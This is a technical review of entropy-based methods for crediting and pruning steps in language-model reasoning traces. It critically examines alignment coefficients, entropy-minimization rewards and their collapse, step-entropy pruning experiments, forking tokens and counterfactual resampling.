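When a model is fine-tuned on worked solutions, each training trace ends in the correct answer, so a step that makes the answer that follows easier to predict also makes the correct answer easier to predict. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this link by favoring traces that end correctly. This gives good reason to expect the assumption to hold after such training, but Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived it from any training objective. The argument also has a gap, because a model trained only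 on correct traces will still make mistakes, and its training data did not show it how uncertain to be after one.

### The test on sixteen models

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight models on four benchmarks: GSM8K, SVAMP (arithmetic word problems with varied wording), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and the algebra problems in MATH. Each model wrote one trace per question, and they sampled 16 continuations from each of several evenly spaced points in it. For each trace they then computed an alignment coefficient, which is the correlation between answer entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer *a*\*, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability:

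$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}_t\big(H(A \mid h_t),\ -\log p(a^* \mid h_t)\big)$$

A coefficient near 1 means the correct answer is most probable where entropy is lowest, and a negative coefficient means it tends to be least probable there. The table gives the averages for seven of the models.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | −0.32 | 0.34 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
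| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Base | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.51 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Reasoning-trained | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

The study includes six models in both base and instruction-tuned versions, giving 24 comparisons across the four benchmarks. The instruction-tuned version had the higher coefficient in 23 of them. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on SVAMP, where the two coefficients were nearly equal. This is strong evidence that post-training affects the coefficient, at least for models of this kind.

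But instruction tuning is not always necessary. Qwen2.5-3B had a coefficient of 0.68 on GSM8K as a base model, and tuning raised it only to 0.74. Perhaps its pretraining data contained many worked solutions, which would fit the theory, but the experiment cannot establish this. Size alone is not sufficient, since the 34-billion-parameter Yi base model had a coefficient of about zero on GSM8K.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also write that reasoning-optimized models have the strongest alignment, but their figures don't support this. The only model they class as trained with reinforcement learning, the distilled DeepSeek-R1, scored below the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on every benchmark. The Qwen model is twice as large, so the comparison is not a fair test of the training method, but one model would be weak evidence even if the sizes matched.

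Text length alone does not explain the coefficients. On 100 GSM8K questions, four models had coefficients between 0.52 and 0.80, which fell to between −0.13 and 0.02 when the tokens within each prefix were shuffled.

To test the effect of training more directly, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K's worked solutions and measured the coefficient every 25 training steps. It was negative early in training, then rose and stayed positive. Differences between model families cannot explain this change. But it may not be due to the correctness of the solutions, because the same training also taught the model to put its answer in a fixed format and then stop. A base model that keeps generating text or gives no readable answer can have misleading entropy for that reason alone. Training a second copy on wrong solutions in the same format would help separate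 the effect of correctness from the effect of format.

None of these experiments tests the assumption directly, as Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues acknowledge. A direct test would estimate the average gain among entropy-lowering steps at every position, which they judged to require too much computation. The alignment coefficient is an imperfect substitute because it compares levels of entropy and surprisal over a whole trace rather than the changes at each step. The opening example has a coefficient of 0.63, which would be fairly high in the table above, yet the entropy score has the wrong sign for two of its three steps. A high coefficient therefore only weakly supports using entropy to divide credit among steps.

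### Where falling entropy stops tracking correctness

Difficulty is the first thing to check. Most of the smaller models had low or negative coefficients on MATH, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute to problems that were too hard for them. This fits the two-answer case, where falling entropy is a bad sign whenever the model favors the wrong answer.

It is harder to believe for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which had the lowest coefficient on MATH. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model scored 85.0% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, with responses averaging 4,200 tokens. The alignment study capped its traces and continuations at 600 tokens each, so many of this model's continuations on MATH probably ended before it answered. The study treated every output without a readable answer as giving the same "null" answer.

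That could produce a negative coefficient without any failure of reasoning. Suppose one of 16 continuations reaches the correct answer at an early point and the other 15 hit the token limit. Entropy is 0.23 nats, because nearly all the outputs fall into the null category. If eight continuations reach the correct answer at a later point, entropy rises to 0.69 nats while the correct answer becomes eight times as probable. The −0.77 may therefore reflect the token limit more than the model, and anyone who measures answer entropy should check how many continuations finished.

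The assumption that falling uncertainty means progress is also likely to fail on unfamiliar and adversarial questions. A model learns from its training data which partial solutions tend to lead to which answers, and those patterns may not hold for a new kind of problem or a question written to mislead. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues expect the assumption to weaken in these cases, but their experiments do not test them separately.

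A model can also be confidently wrong on ordinary questions. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) compares the words at the most and least certain positions in 2,376 responses by Qwen3-4B-Base to mathematics problems. In incorrect responses, words that announce a conclusion were relatively more common at the most certain positions. This result concerns certainty about the next word rather than the answer, but it shows that a model's confidence in stating a conclusion does not indicate that the conclusion is correct.

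Reasoning may strengthen an initial opinion without adding any evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) calls this belief entrenchment and proposes a statistical test for it. If a reasoner weighs evidence properly, nobody can predict from its current belief which way that belief will move next. If a model that initially leans towards an answer reliably leans further towards it by the end, something other than evidence is moving its belief. In such a trace, answer entropy would fall and the steps would receive credit, even though none of them gave a reason to change the probabilities.

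Some tasks, such as writing a short story, have no definite answer. One can still group sampled continuations by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, but no group is the correct one. A fall in entropy then shows only that the story's direction has become more settled.

### Rewarding a model for low entropy

If low entropy goes with correct answers, rewarding it might improve a model without outcome labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says this works only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of its probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions at hand. Most methods that reward low entropy reward certainty about each word the model writes, because this takes no extra sampling. Others reward agreement among sampled answers, which lowers answer entropy more directly.

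Early experiments that rewarded low entropy reported large gains in accuracy. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems with low word-by-word entropy as the only reward. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 42.9%, compared with 42.1% and 43.9% for two standard methods that reward correct answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* rewards low semantic entropy and reports a rise from 33.7% to 51.6% for the same base model on its own set of mathematics benchmarks.

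*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains after about ten updates on a single unlabelled problem, even in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data cleaned of test material. This addresses the concern that Qwen models may have seen the test problems in pretraining. However, part of the improvement in some models is probably better formatting. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains in several model families, but notes that some Qwen mathematics models scored at or near zero before training because they often failed to follow instructions.

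The gains also depend on the model and the task. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated their mathematics training with Llama-3.1-8B, rewarding correct answers raised average accuracy from 19.6% to 25.6%, while rewarding low word-by-word entropy raised it only to 19.9%. In the alignment study, the instruction-tuned version of this model had positive coefficients on all four benchmarks, so a positive coefficient does not guarantee that rewarding low entropy will help. On a task that involves predicting how a particular person would react to a new situation from some of their known values, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.9% before training and 66.0% to 66.3% afterwards.

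Longer training tends to undo the gains. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), accuracy averaged over 16 repetitions peaked at around the tenth update and then fell, while entropy kept falling. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself, and found the same rise and fall in accuracy with each. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by using a validation set to decide when to stop, which presumably required some known answers.

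*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes a small model that, after a few updates under an entropy reward, produced the same character in response to every prompt. Training with the paper's own reward, self-certainty, which measures how far each next-word distribution is from uniform, avoided that collapse. But in a later study of programming, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four certainty rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell most under self-certainty. It was 9.3% after 200 updates, whereas training with a reward for passing tests had reached 15.4% after 100. Under all four certainty rewards, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer.

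### Why the reward amplifies mistakes

He and colleagues explain the rise and fall by analyzing majority voting, in which a trace earns a reward if its answer matches the most common answer among the samples. Let *p* be the current probability of the majority answer. If training continued to its optimum with this reward held fixed, the probability would become

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

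where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its current behavior. Suppose *e*^(1/β) is 3 and the model has the distribution from step 1 of the opening example, with 0.7 on a wrong answer and 0.2 on the correct one. One round raises the wrong answer to 0.875 and lowers the correct one to 0.083. A second round moves them to 0.955 and 0.030. Entropy falls each time. Real training moves only part of the way in each update, but in the same direction, and it settles on the initial majority answer as long as that answer stays in the majority.

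He and colleagues got results close to this prediction when they trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. The model's most probable answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training strengthened the initial preference, whether or not it was correct.

In a further experiment, He and colleagues chose six problems on which the most highly rewarded sample was mostly wrong, and trained on each separately. The model still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Better accuracy after training with an entropy reward is therefore poor evidence that the reward identified good reasoning in the training traces.

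Wrong majority answers seem to cause the eventual collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares ordinary majority voting with a version that hides the cases where the majority is wrong, and the second version stays stable. Hiding those cases requires knowing the correct answers.

Collapse also depends on how many problems the model trains on. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, starts from the finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but failed with 512 or more. All the problems share the same network, so an update on one can nudge the answers to the rest, for example towards a favorite number. In Ding's mathematical model, each problem settles on its own answer more slowly as the number of problems grows, while the shared bias grows at the same rate. With enough problems, the bias takes over before the individual answers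 have settled. The critical number is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is the strength of the link between problems, and *G* is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ therefore cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In a small network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which supports the explanation. However, the theory's predictions from the network's initial state underestimated how often collapse would occur.

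Training of this kind also makes uncertainty less useful as a measurement. Jin and colleagues found that certainty rose for correct and incorrect programs alike, which shrank the gap between them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that even when models are rewarded for correct answers rather than confidence, a more severe loss of entropy goes with a worse match between confidence and accuracy. This finding is in tension with the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens the link between entropy and correctness, though both can be true because entropy may still fall at the right points in a trace while the model is too confident overall. Researchers should still recheck the link after each round of training.

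### Rewarding low entropy only in correct traces

A safer method is to reward low entropy only when the final answer is correct, which requires outcome labels. Wei and colleagues do this in InfoDensity. They divide a trace into *T* chunks of 50 tokens and average the model's next-word entropy over each chunk to get *H*ₜ. They then replace each value with the highest value from that point to the end:

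$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{T \log 20}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(H_t, H_{t+1}, \dots, H_T)$$

The maximum reduces the credit for a temporary drop in entropy. Applying the same rule to the answer entropies in the opening example would change 1.05, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.22 to 1.05, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.22. Credit for the misleading first step would shrink from 0.25 to 0.11, and the penalty for the correction would disappear. The rule helps here only because the trace recovered. A trace that stayed confident in a wrong answer would keep its high score, but InfoDensity gives every incorrect trace a reward of zero.

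InfoDensity also favors responses that are shorter than the other attempts at the same problem. Over four benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 36.5% to 50.8% and cut the average response from 11,100 tokens to 7,500. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.1% and length fell by about half. The smaller model solved 27.6% of the problems it had previously failed, and in almost all of these cases it had originally run out of tokens before answering. Much of its improvement therefore came from finishing within the token limit. Since the reward also depends on correctness and length, the gains cannot all be attributed to the entropy term.

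Wei and colleagues tested whether the drop in entropy from one step to the next could separate correct steps from the first wrong one in solutions from ProcessBench. They used five models to compute the average next-word entropy of each step. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53, about as good as guessing. Other models had written those solutions, so the signal might be stronger in a model's own traces.

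## Using the entropy of a step's own words

Next-word entropy, which InfoDensity averages over chunks of a trace, is the easiest score to compute for a single step. It requires only the next-token probabilities saved as the model writes, not a correct answer, a rollout or a second model. Some methods use it to decide which steps to delete, assuming that a step the model could easily predict cannot have added much.

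### Token entropy and step entropy

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. If the text so far is "12 + 13 =" and the model gives 25 a probability of 0.99 and 26 a probability of 0.01, the token entropy is 0.08 bits. If the model has just finished a sentence and gives "So" a probability of 0.4, "Then" 0.3, "Wait" 0.2 and "But" 0.1, the token entropy is 1.85 bits.

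Step entropy combines these values over the *M* tokens of a step, either as a sum or as an average:

$$H_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} H_j, \qquad H_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} H_j$$

The table applies both versions to three steps with invented entropies.

| Step | Tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 + 13 = 25." | 6 | 0.6 bits | 0.10 bits |
| "Hmm, wait, maybe I should double each number before adding them." | 15 | 18 bits | 1.20 bits |
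| A long restatement of the question | 60 | 3 bits | 0.05 bits |

The long, hesitant step scores highest whether we sum or average the entropy of its words. The sum ranks the restatement above the calculation because the restatement is longer, while the average ranks it below.

An average can also hide a single important choice. If one token in a 50-token step has an entropy of 2 bits and the rest have none, the average is 0.04 bits. *GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages over short windows and keeps only some of them, such as the most uncertain ones or those at the start of the step.

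Both versions measure uncertainty about the next word, which is different from uncertainty about the answer. Entropy may be high when the model could write either "So" or "Therefore", even if it would give the same answer after both. It may also be close to zero while the model is copying out the question and could still give many different answers.

Token entropy also doesn't depend on which token the model picks. After "12 + 13 =", it is 0.08 bits whether the model writes 25 or 26. The correct and wrong sums therefore get nearly the same step entropy, even though they lead to different answers.

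### A limit on what a predictable step can add

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, give a mathematical argument for treating low-entropy steps as redundant. Let *S*ⱼ be a step, *A* the final answer and *R* all the other steps, both earlier and later. The information that the step adds about the answer, for someone who already has all the other steps, is

$$I(S_j; A \mid R) = H(S_j \mid R) - H(S_j \mid R, A) \le H(S_j \mid R) \le H(S_j \mid S_{<j})$$

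The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative. The second holds because *R* includes everything before the step, written *S*₍<ⱼ₎, and also knowing the later steps cannot raise the average uncertainty about the step. The last quantity is the summed step entropy, averaged over the traces the model might write. If the earlier text leaves only one way to write a step, the step can't add any information.

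This proof is sound, but it does not show that a model can do without its low-entropy steps, because the bound ignores the work of computing a result. "12 + 13 = 25" has almost no entropy because the numbers determine the result, yet a model may need to write that result before it can go on. The earlier theory of usable information takes limited computation into account for this reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that changes in step value have the same weakness.

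A model that always picks its most probable token can write only one trace for each question. Every step then has zero entropy, so the bound implies that no step adds any information, even if the model would fail without the trace.

The bound also describes an average over many traces. If a model writes 26 instead of 25 once in a hundred attempts, the sum carries little information on average. But in the one trace where it writes 26, that step accounts for the wrong answer. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that some low-entropy tokens are overconfident errors.

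The bound assumes that the reader still has the later steps, so it also doesn't measure what would happen if the model had never written the step. The later step "2 × 25 = 50" already shows that the sum was 25, so the sum adds nothing new, whatever its entropy, even though the model may have needed it to write that later step.

High entropy is even less informative, because entropy is only an upper bound. A step can have 18 bits of entropy just because there are many ways to phrase an irrelevant remark.

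Li and colleagues extend the bound to groups of steps by adding up their entropies, but the sum soon becomes too large to be useful. In one of their tests, pruning removed about 5,750 tokens from the average trace on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Even if those tokens averaged only 0.01 bits each, the bound would be over 57 bits. An AIME answer has at most 10 bits of entropy, so the deleted steps could contain all the information about the answer without violating the bound.

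Li and colleagues recommend the average entropy per token because the sum favors long steps, but the bound does not hold for the average. Suppose that nine tokens of a ten-token step are forced and the tenth is an even choice between two words that settles the answer. The step can carry 1 bit of information about the answer. Its summed entropy is 1 bit, which satisfies the bound, but its average entropy is only 0.1 bits.

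### The pruning experiments

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 50 mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They split each finished trace at blank lines, replaced some steps with a placeholder and had the model answer from what remained. They recommend using the average entropy, but their description of the procedure refers to the summed entropy.

Masking the lowest-entropy steps first left accuracy at its original 74% until 80% of the steps were masked. When steps were masked at random, accuracy began to fall at about 40%. Masking the highest-entropy steps first lowered accuracy immediately, and beyond 40% the model did worse than with no reasoning trace.

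The apparent advantage of low-entropy pruning may come largely from removing short steps, because the comparison counts steps rather than tokens. Li and colleagues report that the lowest-entropy 80% of steps contained about 40% of the tokens, so the steps they kept were on average about six times as long as those they masked. Masking 40% of steps at random also removes about 40% of the tokens on average, so under both rules accuracy began to fall after the model had lost roughly the same number of tokens. Masking the highest-entropy 40% of steps would have removed more than 60% of the tokens.

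Li and colleagues then masked the lowest-entropy 80% of steps in traces from four models. The table gives percent accuracy with the full trace and after pruning.

| Model | Math500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens removed on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 88.2 → 88.2 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 35.7 → 35.7 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 84.4 → 82.2 | 65.5 → 58.6 | 58.6 → 51.7 | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 → 91.1 | 79.3 → 81.5 | 76.9 → 76.0 | 45% |
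| QwQ-32B | 92.4 → 91.8 | 79.1 → 74.1 | 66.7 → 65.5 | 55% |

Pruning had little effect on accuracy on Math500, the 500-problem sample of MATH. Accuracy fell more on AIME, but each year's set has only 30 problems, and the two DeepSeek models each lost just two correct answers on the 2024 set. The rise for Qwen3-8B may not be an improvement, because its percentages match 23 correct answers out of 29 before pruning and 22 out of 27 after, which suggests that the number of problems counted changed.

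Larger datasets give a clearer estimate of how much pruning lowers accuracy. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.2% on a set of about 40,000 problems and from 48.4% to 47.3% on another of about 90,000. The losses are small, but with so many problems they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Unchanged accuracy after pruning is informative only if the model needed the trace. On grade-school problems, QwQ-32B scored 93.6% with the pruned trace and 93.9% with no trace, so the test could not have shown which steps mattered. On AIME 2024, it scored 62.1% with no trace, 74.1% with the pruned trace and 79.1% with the full one. The remaining steps clearly helped on AIME, but some of the removed steps apparently did too.

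### Comparing entropy with random choice at equal length

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a fairer comparison. Whole sentences were kept until they filled a fixed share of the original tokens, between 1% and 90%, and the model then had to answer immediately. One version kept the sentences with the highest average entropy, which amounts to deleting low-entropy steps. Another kept the lowest-entropy sentences, and a third kept sentences chosen at random.

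Keeping high-entropy sentences did worse than keeping randomly chosen ones for all six models on AIME 2025. It also scored lower for all six on a set of logic puzzles, though some gaps were negligible. Keeping low-entropy sentences was no better overall. On AIME 2025 it roughly matched random choice for three models and did much worse for two.

Besides deleting a different length of text, the later study used sentences instead of paragraphs and averages instead of sums, and it did not test the DeepSeek models. It therefore does not show that the earlier measurements were wrong. But it is good evidence that much of a finished trace can be deleted without affecting the answer, and that entropy is a poor guide to which parts to delete.

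Results for individual tokens are stronger evidence against the idea that predictable text is redundant. On mathematics problems, keeping the *lowest*-entropy tokens usually worked better than keeping random ones. The paper attributes this to digits, which are easy to predict partly because there are so few of them. With each kept token's original internal activations restored, low-entropy tokens without digits did worse than random choice on Math500, while digits alone did best. Those activations also carry information from the deleted text, so the digits were not sufficient by themselves. Still, the results of forced calculations seem to be among the most predictable and most useful parts of a trace.

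### What masking a finished trace can show

Masking steps in a finished trace tests whether the model can state the answer from the remaining text, but not whether it could have written that text without the masked steps. For example, if we mask "12 + 13 = 25", the model can still read the answer off "2 × 25 = 50".

Masking can therefore make an important step look unnecessary. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a model can still recover the correct answer from other steps after an important one has changed, and *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that models often restate the content of a removed sentence later. Masking can also make a step look more important than it is. A trace full of gaps is unlike the text a model normally reads, so accuracy may fall even if nothing essential is missing.

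Masking is more useful for comparing two scores under the same conditions. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, always masking the step that stated the answer. They found that a score based on interventions in the model generally preserved accuracy better than step entropy.

Training a model to write shorter traces comes closer to testing whether it needs the missing steps, because it must write the later steps without them. Li and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model first on pruned traces and then with rewards for correct answers and for skipping steps. Its traces became 57% shorter on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.1%, and about a third shorter on Math500, where accuracy fell from 88.2% to 85.0%. The model could therefore manage with much less text, but without a comparison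 model trained on randomly pruned traces, the result doesn't show that entropy had identified the right steps to remove.

### High-entropy words as decision points

High entropy may still mark the places where a trace could go in different directions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured token entropy at over a million positions in Qwen3-8B's responses to AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. Among common tokens, "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose" had some of the highest average entropies, while the lowest belonged mostly to word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The paper calls the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens".

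One experiment tested whether these forks matter by changing the sampling temperature separately for the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy and for the rest. Lowering the temperature for the high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy far more than lowering it for the others. Part of this difference was inevitable, because a token with a probability of 0.999 has almost no randomness to remove. Raising the temperature for the low-entropy tokens could reduce the output to nonsense, so those tokens matter too, even though the model rarely varies them.

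Wang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, updating it only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. It scored 7.7 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 than a model trained on all tokens. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods performed about equally well. Training only on the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse. This is good evidence that training has the most to change at high-entropy positions. It is weaker evidence about how much those positions contribute to the answer, since the answer may also depend on a calculation that the model has already fully learned.

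Many high-entropy tokens are not decisions about how to solve the problem. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model splitting probability between "company" and "company's", which raises entropy without affecting the reasoning. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found that the uncertain tokens include planning words such as "Maybe" and "Wait", but also fragments of formulas such as "sqrt" and "frac".

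*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that terms such as "sqrt" and "times", along with formatting symbols, dominated the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy. Words such as "Wait" and "Perhaps" were among the tokens the model had given the lowest probability. This seems to conflict with the word list from Wang and colleagues, possibly because they averaged the entropy of each common word over all its appearances. A word can often appear where the model is very uncertain without having a high average.

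A model's uncertainty about its words can also fall while its plans become more varied. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", from the rest of the text. As Qwen models trained, their token entropy on the ordinary text fell while their planning phrases grew more varied. Because most of a trace is ordinary text, the overall average entropy could wrongly suggest that the models were exploring less.

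### Words that coincide with information about the answer

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, looked for important words by estimating the mutual information between the model's internal representation of each token and its representation of the correct answer. For this estimate, they used the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. Unlike step entropy, this method requires the correct answer.

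The estimate stayed fairly level for most of a trace and rose sharply at a few tokens. Qian and colleagues counted a value as a peak if it exceeded the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. Peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of tokens, depending on the model. When they converted the representations at these peaks into the most probable next word, common results included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore".

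Some of these words also have high token entropy, but token entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next word, while a peak means that an internal representation is statistically related to the correct answer. The peaks are also hard to interpret as credit. Qian and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the probability of error is lower when the representations carry more information *in total*, counting only what each one adds to those before it. But they measure each representation against the answer separately, so a model that repeats the same information could produce a second peak without making progress.

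One experiment set the probabilities of words such as "So" and "Wait" to zero, so that the model could never write them. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell substantially, while banning the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. But "So" and "Wait" are very common in reasoning traces, and a random token may hardly ever appear. Unless the two groups were equally common, the comparison partly measures how often each ban disrupted the text. Banning a word everywhere also shows only that the model relies on that kind of word, not that any particular "Wait" helped.

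### The pattern of entropy across a trace

High entropy can mean that a model is exploring useful alternatives or that it is lost. Its level at one step often can't distinguish the two, so several studies measure how it changes over the trace. Wei and colleagues found that the change at a single step identified errors no better than guessing, but that average entropy fell to a lower level in correct solutions than in incorrect ones for all five models they tested. *ERR+* (2026) also reports steeper falls in correct traces on AIME 2024. Zhao found that a steady fall in answer entropy predicted correctness, while the size of the total fall did not.

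*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* tests whether good reasoning spreads information evenly, as human speakers are thought to do to avoid overloading their listeners. It computes the average token entropy of each step and rescales the values in each trace to run from 0 to 1. The variance of these values measures how uneven the trace is overall. A second measure counts sudden jumps, meaning changes between neighbouring steps that are more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change.

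The experiments sampled five traces per question and used each measure to choose one. The table shows the resulting accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Rule for choosing a trace | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average accuracy) | 40% | 33% | 67% |
| Lowest entropy | 48% | 34% | 60% |
| Fewest sudden jumps | 53% | 39% | 69% |
| Most uneven overall | 52% | 37% | 70% |

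Choosing the trace with the fewest jumps matched or beat the average in all 12 combinations of three models and four mathematics benchmarks. It also matched or beat choosing the trace with the lowest entropy, which did worse than average in six of the 12. These results support the idea that the pattern of entropy can be more informative than its level.

The evidence for choosing the most uneven trace is much weaker, despite the paper's conclusion that correct reasoning is uneven overall. That rule beat the average in six combinations and fell below it in five. On one benchmark, the Llama model did better with the most even traces (27%) than with the most uneven ones (18%). Variance also ignores the order of the steps, so a trace whose entropy falls steadily gets the same score as one with the same values in random order.

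The jump count has a different weakness. The experiments did not divide it by the number of steps, and longer traces have more chances to contain a jump, so choosing the trace with the fewest jumps may partly mean choosing the shortest one. Comparing traces of similar length would help separate the two effects. Even then, a trace with few jumps could contain a useless step, and a jump could occur at a step that corrects a mistake.

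## Replacing a step and resampling what follows

A researcher can test whether an answer depends on a step by having the model write a different step in its place and checking whether the final answer changes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this one token at a time in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question. Then, at each token of its response, they swapped in every alternative the model had given at least a 5% probability and sampled 30 continuations from each.

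One of their questions required identifying the American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the model's most common final answer until the point where its first step named the actress. There the model wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born on the same date five years earlier, and the final answers switched almost entirely to Mia Sara. Using a statistical test, they found at least one such abrupt change in 27% of responses to grade-school mathematics problems, 63% of responses to a task about joining the last letters of names, and none of the responses to a task about coin flips. Some changes happened at tokens that look trivial, such as an opening parenthesis.

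### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues apply the same idea to whole sentences. For a sentence *S*, they take 100 rollouts from just before it, in which the model may write any sentence *T* in its place, and 100 rollouts from just after it. They discard the rollouts in which *T* means much the same as *S*. The counterfactual importance of *S* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers that remain and the answers that follow *S*:

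$$\text{importance}(S) = D\big(\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A \mid S)\,\big)$$

Here *A*′ is the final answer after a replacement, *A* is the final answer after *S*, and *T* ≉ *S* means that *T* and *S* differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues use an embedding model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and treat two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their lists is below 0.8.

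Suppose the model is again solving z = 2(u + v), with u = 12 and v = 13, and has just written "Add first, then double". A model that misreads the brackets might instead double 12 and add 13, which gives 37. The table uses invented counts.

| Sentence at this point | Rollouts | Answer 50 | Answer 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| A replacement with the same meaning | 80 | 72 | 8 |
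| A replacement with a different meaning | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Of the different replacements, 40% lead to the answer 50 and 60% lead to 37, so the importance is 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.1), or 1.08 bits. Without the filter, all 100 replacements count, and 80% of them lead to 50. The divergence is then only 0.06 bits, because the model would usually have written the same plan again. The change in step value is small for the same reason.

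The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so it also works on questions with no known answer, as long as someone can tell which final answers are the same.

The unfiltered version seems more likely to underestimate the contribution of sentences that the model would nearly always write, although Bogdan and colleagues write that it may overestimate it. If replacements with the same meaning as the original lead to the same answers, the unfiltered score can't exceed the filtered score multiplied by the share of replacements that differ in meaning. In the example, that limit is 20% of 1.08 bits, or about 0.22 bits.

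### Forced answers favor calculations, and resampling favors plans

Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to the 20 traces from their 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems. They had selected the problems from 1,000 candidates by running the model ten times on each. They left out the end of each trace, where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

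GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. About a third were calculations, 15.5% stated a plan and 14% managed uncertainty, for example by expressing doubt or backtracking. For comparison, Bogdan and colleagues forced the reasoning model to answer 100 times before and after each sentence and measured how much the two sets of answers diverged.

The two methods ranked the sentences very differently. Calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, but planning and uncertainty management ranked above both calculations and recalled facts with resampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar resampling results on the same problems.

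Both rankings can be right, because a forced answer depends on the result already being written in the reasoning, while a model that may continue will usually reach that result anyway. Replacing the plan can completely change the reasoning that follows.

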